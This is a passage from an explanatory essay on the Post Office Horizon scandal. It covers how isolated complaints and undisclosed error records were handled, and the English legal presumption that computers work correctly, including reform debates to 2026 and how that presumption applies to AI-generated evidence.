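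In December 2019, the High Court ruled on a claim by Alan Bates and more than 500 others. It found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024, Parliament passed an act quashing most of the others in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without separate appeals, and Scotland followed with its own.

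The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). That volume dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair said that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). They will cover who knew what and when, so for now the best evidence on that comes from judgments, internal documents and testimony. By October 2026, the government had settled 87 per cent of compensation claims and paid more than £1.7 billion (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*).

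### Complaints judged one at a time

In 2003, Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the adviser's instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She says the Post Office told her that nobody else had this problem, and many other subpostmasters gave the inquiry similar accounts. Some of the helpline staff may have believed this was true. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has since admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*).

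A single complaint was weak evidence, since a dishonest manager would also blame the computer. Suppose the Post Office was 99 per cent sure that Horizon was sound, and a complaint like Hamilton's was only twice as likely if it was faulty. One complaint would raise the probability of a fault from 1 to 2 per cent. But each further independent complaint doubles the odds, so after ten they would be

(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3 to 1,

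a probability of 91 per cent. If staff judge each complaint without counting the earlier ones, they stay at 2 per cent however many people ring.

This calculation assumes that the complaints were independent. Before the 2009 article, most subpostmasters did not know about one another. This isolation made it harder for them to defend themselves, but it made their complaints stronger evidence because they were unlikely to have copied each other.

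The Post Office could also point out that Horizon handled millions of transactions correctly. In the High Court case, the Post Office's expert used the very large number of monthly branch accounts to argue that a bug was unlikely to explain any particular claimant's loss. The judge rejected the calculation. It is weak because claimants are not a random sample of branches. Suppose that each year Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one branch in 1,000, and one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals. In a network of 12,000 branches, that makes 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones, so half of the subpostmasters with shortfalls are innocent even though Horizon's accounts are correct for about 99.9 per cent of branches.

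### Error records that subpostmasters could not see

To show that Horizon was at fault, a subpostmaster needed information that only Fujitsu and the Post Office had. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the High Court case. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and the Post Office denied this for years.

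Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial for theft in October 2010. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults but received only some of what they requested. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had affected the accounts of dozens of branches. Notes of their meeting listed the risks of the bug becoming widely known, including that it might affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sent her to prison.

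### An organisation that needed the system to be right

By then the Post Office had a great deal to lose from admitting a serious fault in Horizon, because its accounts and the convictions it had already won depended on the system. An internal report in August 2010 warned that the Post Office would have to disclose in court the results of any independent review it commissioned, and that any sign that it doubted the system could halt its prosecutions.

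The Post Office later hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, whose interim report in July 2013 described two defects that had affected 76 branches. That month, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer had testified for the Post Office, including at Misra's trial. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in 2015 and did not disclose the barrister's advice to the people it had prosecuted until 2020.

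Deference to a computer explains only part of the case. Jurors, judges and many managers may have sincerely trusted Horizon, but some staff knew of particular bugs and kept quiet about them. One scandal also cannot show how often organisations ignore isolated reports of computer error, because faults that a supplier fixes after the first call do not lead to inquiries.

The Post Office may have kept this habit even after Horizon was discredited. Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent over £100 million defending its position on Horizon and was now opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). When he first raised Capture, the Post Office told him it had no information about the program.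 Lloyd reports that an investigation into pre-Horizon software is now under way.

### Guilty pleas

The Post Office charged Hamilton with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money. The Post Office stated in an internal memo that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

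A guilty plea is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty people are more likely to enter one than innocent people. For an innocent person who faces prison, cannot see the error records, and has signed a false account, pleading guilty to the lesser charge may be the safest choice, so such a plea gives a court almost no evidence about the software.

The Post Office used its successes in court to discourage further challenges. After Misra's conviction, one of its lawyers wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". Many of the hundreds of convictions relied on the same software and the same undisclosed records, but they looked like separate confirmations that Horizon was reliable, much as the *Cureus* article looked like a second source for bixonimania.

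### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the side relying on a computer document as evidence to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. That side also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any malfunction had not affected the document's contents.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It thought the section impractical and relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from data entry mistakes. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect the next year, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

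Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must then prove that it worked, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Such evidence can be very hard for a defendant to produce. Subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the forensic accounting skills to find faults in Horizon, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) notes that the presumption also matters when people dispute payments.

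There is some doubt about how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on Post Office Scandal, a website that follows the case, says its author knows of no proceedings against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. A court could also reach much the same result without it. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls, and the Post Office then sued him. In 2007, the judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He represented himself, lost, and went bankrupt.

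Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. Years after its repeal, Fujitsu employees still signed witness statements that repeated its wording almost exactly, including that the system had been working properly. The government accepts that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, though it says defendants might be better able to question the evidence (National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*). An enforceable right to see the list of known faults might have helped Misra more than a change in who had the burden of proof.

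### Reform by late 2026

Nine experts warned the government in November 2020 that the legal presumption that computers work correctly was unsafe. According to the Law Gazette, they objected that it treats a computer as either working or not, although any large program can work on most days and fail in particular circumstances. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025.

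In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti and other members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, agreed that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she said such a broad change might bring criminal courts to a standstill, because they rely every day on computer evidence such as text messages, medical records and driving licence printouts (Parallel Parliament).

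A revised amendment in March was meant to meet that objection. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would therefore have needed no proof of reliability. Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India had stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government offered to change the rules of court instead (Parallel Parliament).

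The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed a draft in May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and machine evidence, a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption.

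The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, came into force in October and left the part on hearsay unchanged. No final rule on computer evidence appears to have followed, and the presumption still applies.

### AI output as evidence

The ministry's 2025 paper proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, algorithms and programs like Horizon. The reform would exclude material that a device only records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. The new rules would therefore not apply to 10,000 messages from a suspect's phone, but would presumably apply to an AI summary of them.

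Until then, English law has no special rule for AI, and the presumption fits AI badly. A language model that invents a court case is doing what its training led it to do, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not make its answer more likely to be true. Restoring section 69 would not solve this. PROBabLE Futures, a research group that studies AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption were outdated, because police and prosecutors now use systems whose outputs are only probable. Their examples include face matching and witness statements written with generative AI.

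An American proposal avoids this difficulty by testing whether the method is reliable. Draft Rule 707, which appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to pass the same tests as an expert's opinion. These include whether the data are sufficient and whether a reliable method was reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the federal advisory committee on evidence reviewed the draft again in May 2026.

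### How far the comparison with AI answers goes

Subpostmasters were better placed than most chatbot users to notice an error. They knew their own takings, and a false shortfall cost them money, so they had good reason to complain. A tenant who misses an appeal deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may never trace the mistake to the chatbot. Few complaints about a chatbot are therefore weaker evidence that it is reliable than few complaints about Horizon would have been.

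In other respects, AI answers are easier to challenge. Oumi put 4,000 questions to Google and published the share it got wrong, but no outsider could test Horizon in this way. A chatbot user can also put the same question to another company's model or look for the answer elsewhere, whereas subpostmasters could not run their accounts on a rival system and compare the results.

A published error rate does not settle a complaint about one particular answer, and asking the question again may not produce the same answer. Users who did not save the answer may have to rely on the company's records to prove what it said, much as subpostmasters depended on Fujitsu's. The publisher in the Munich case could at least show the court what Google's overview had said.

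AI use most resembles Horizon when an organisation uses AI output against someone else, as West Midlands Police did with the match that Copilot invented. A rival chatbot without access to the case file is little help to a defendant. During the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove that a computer was wrong without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. For an AI-written summary, proper access would mean at least knowing the model's name and version and seeing the instructions and documents it was given.
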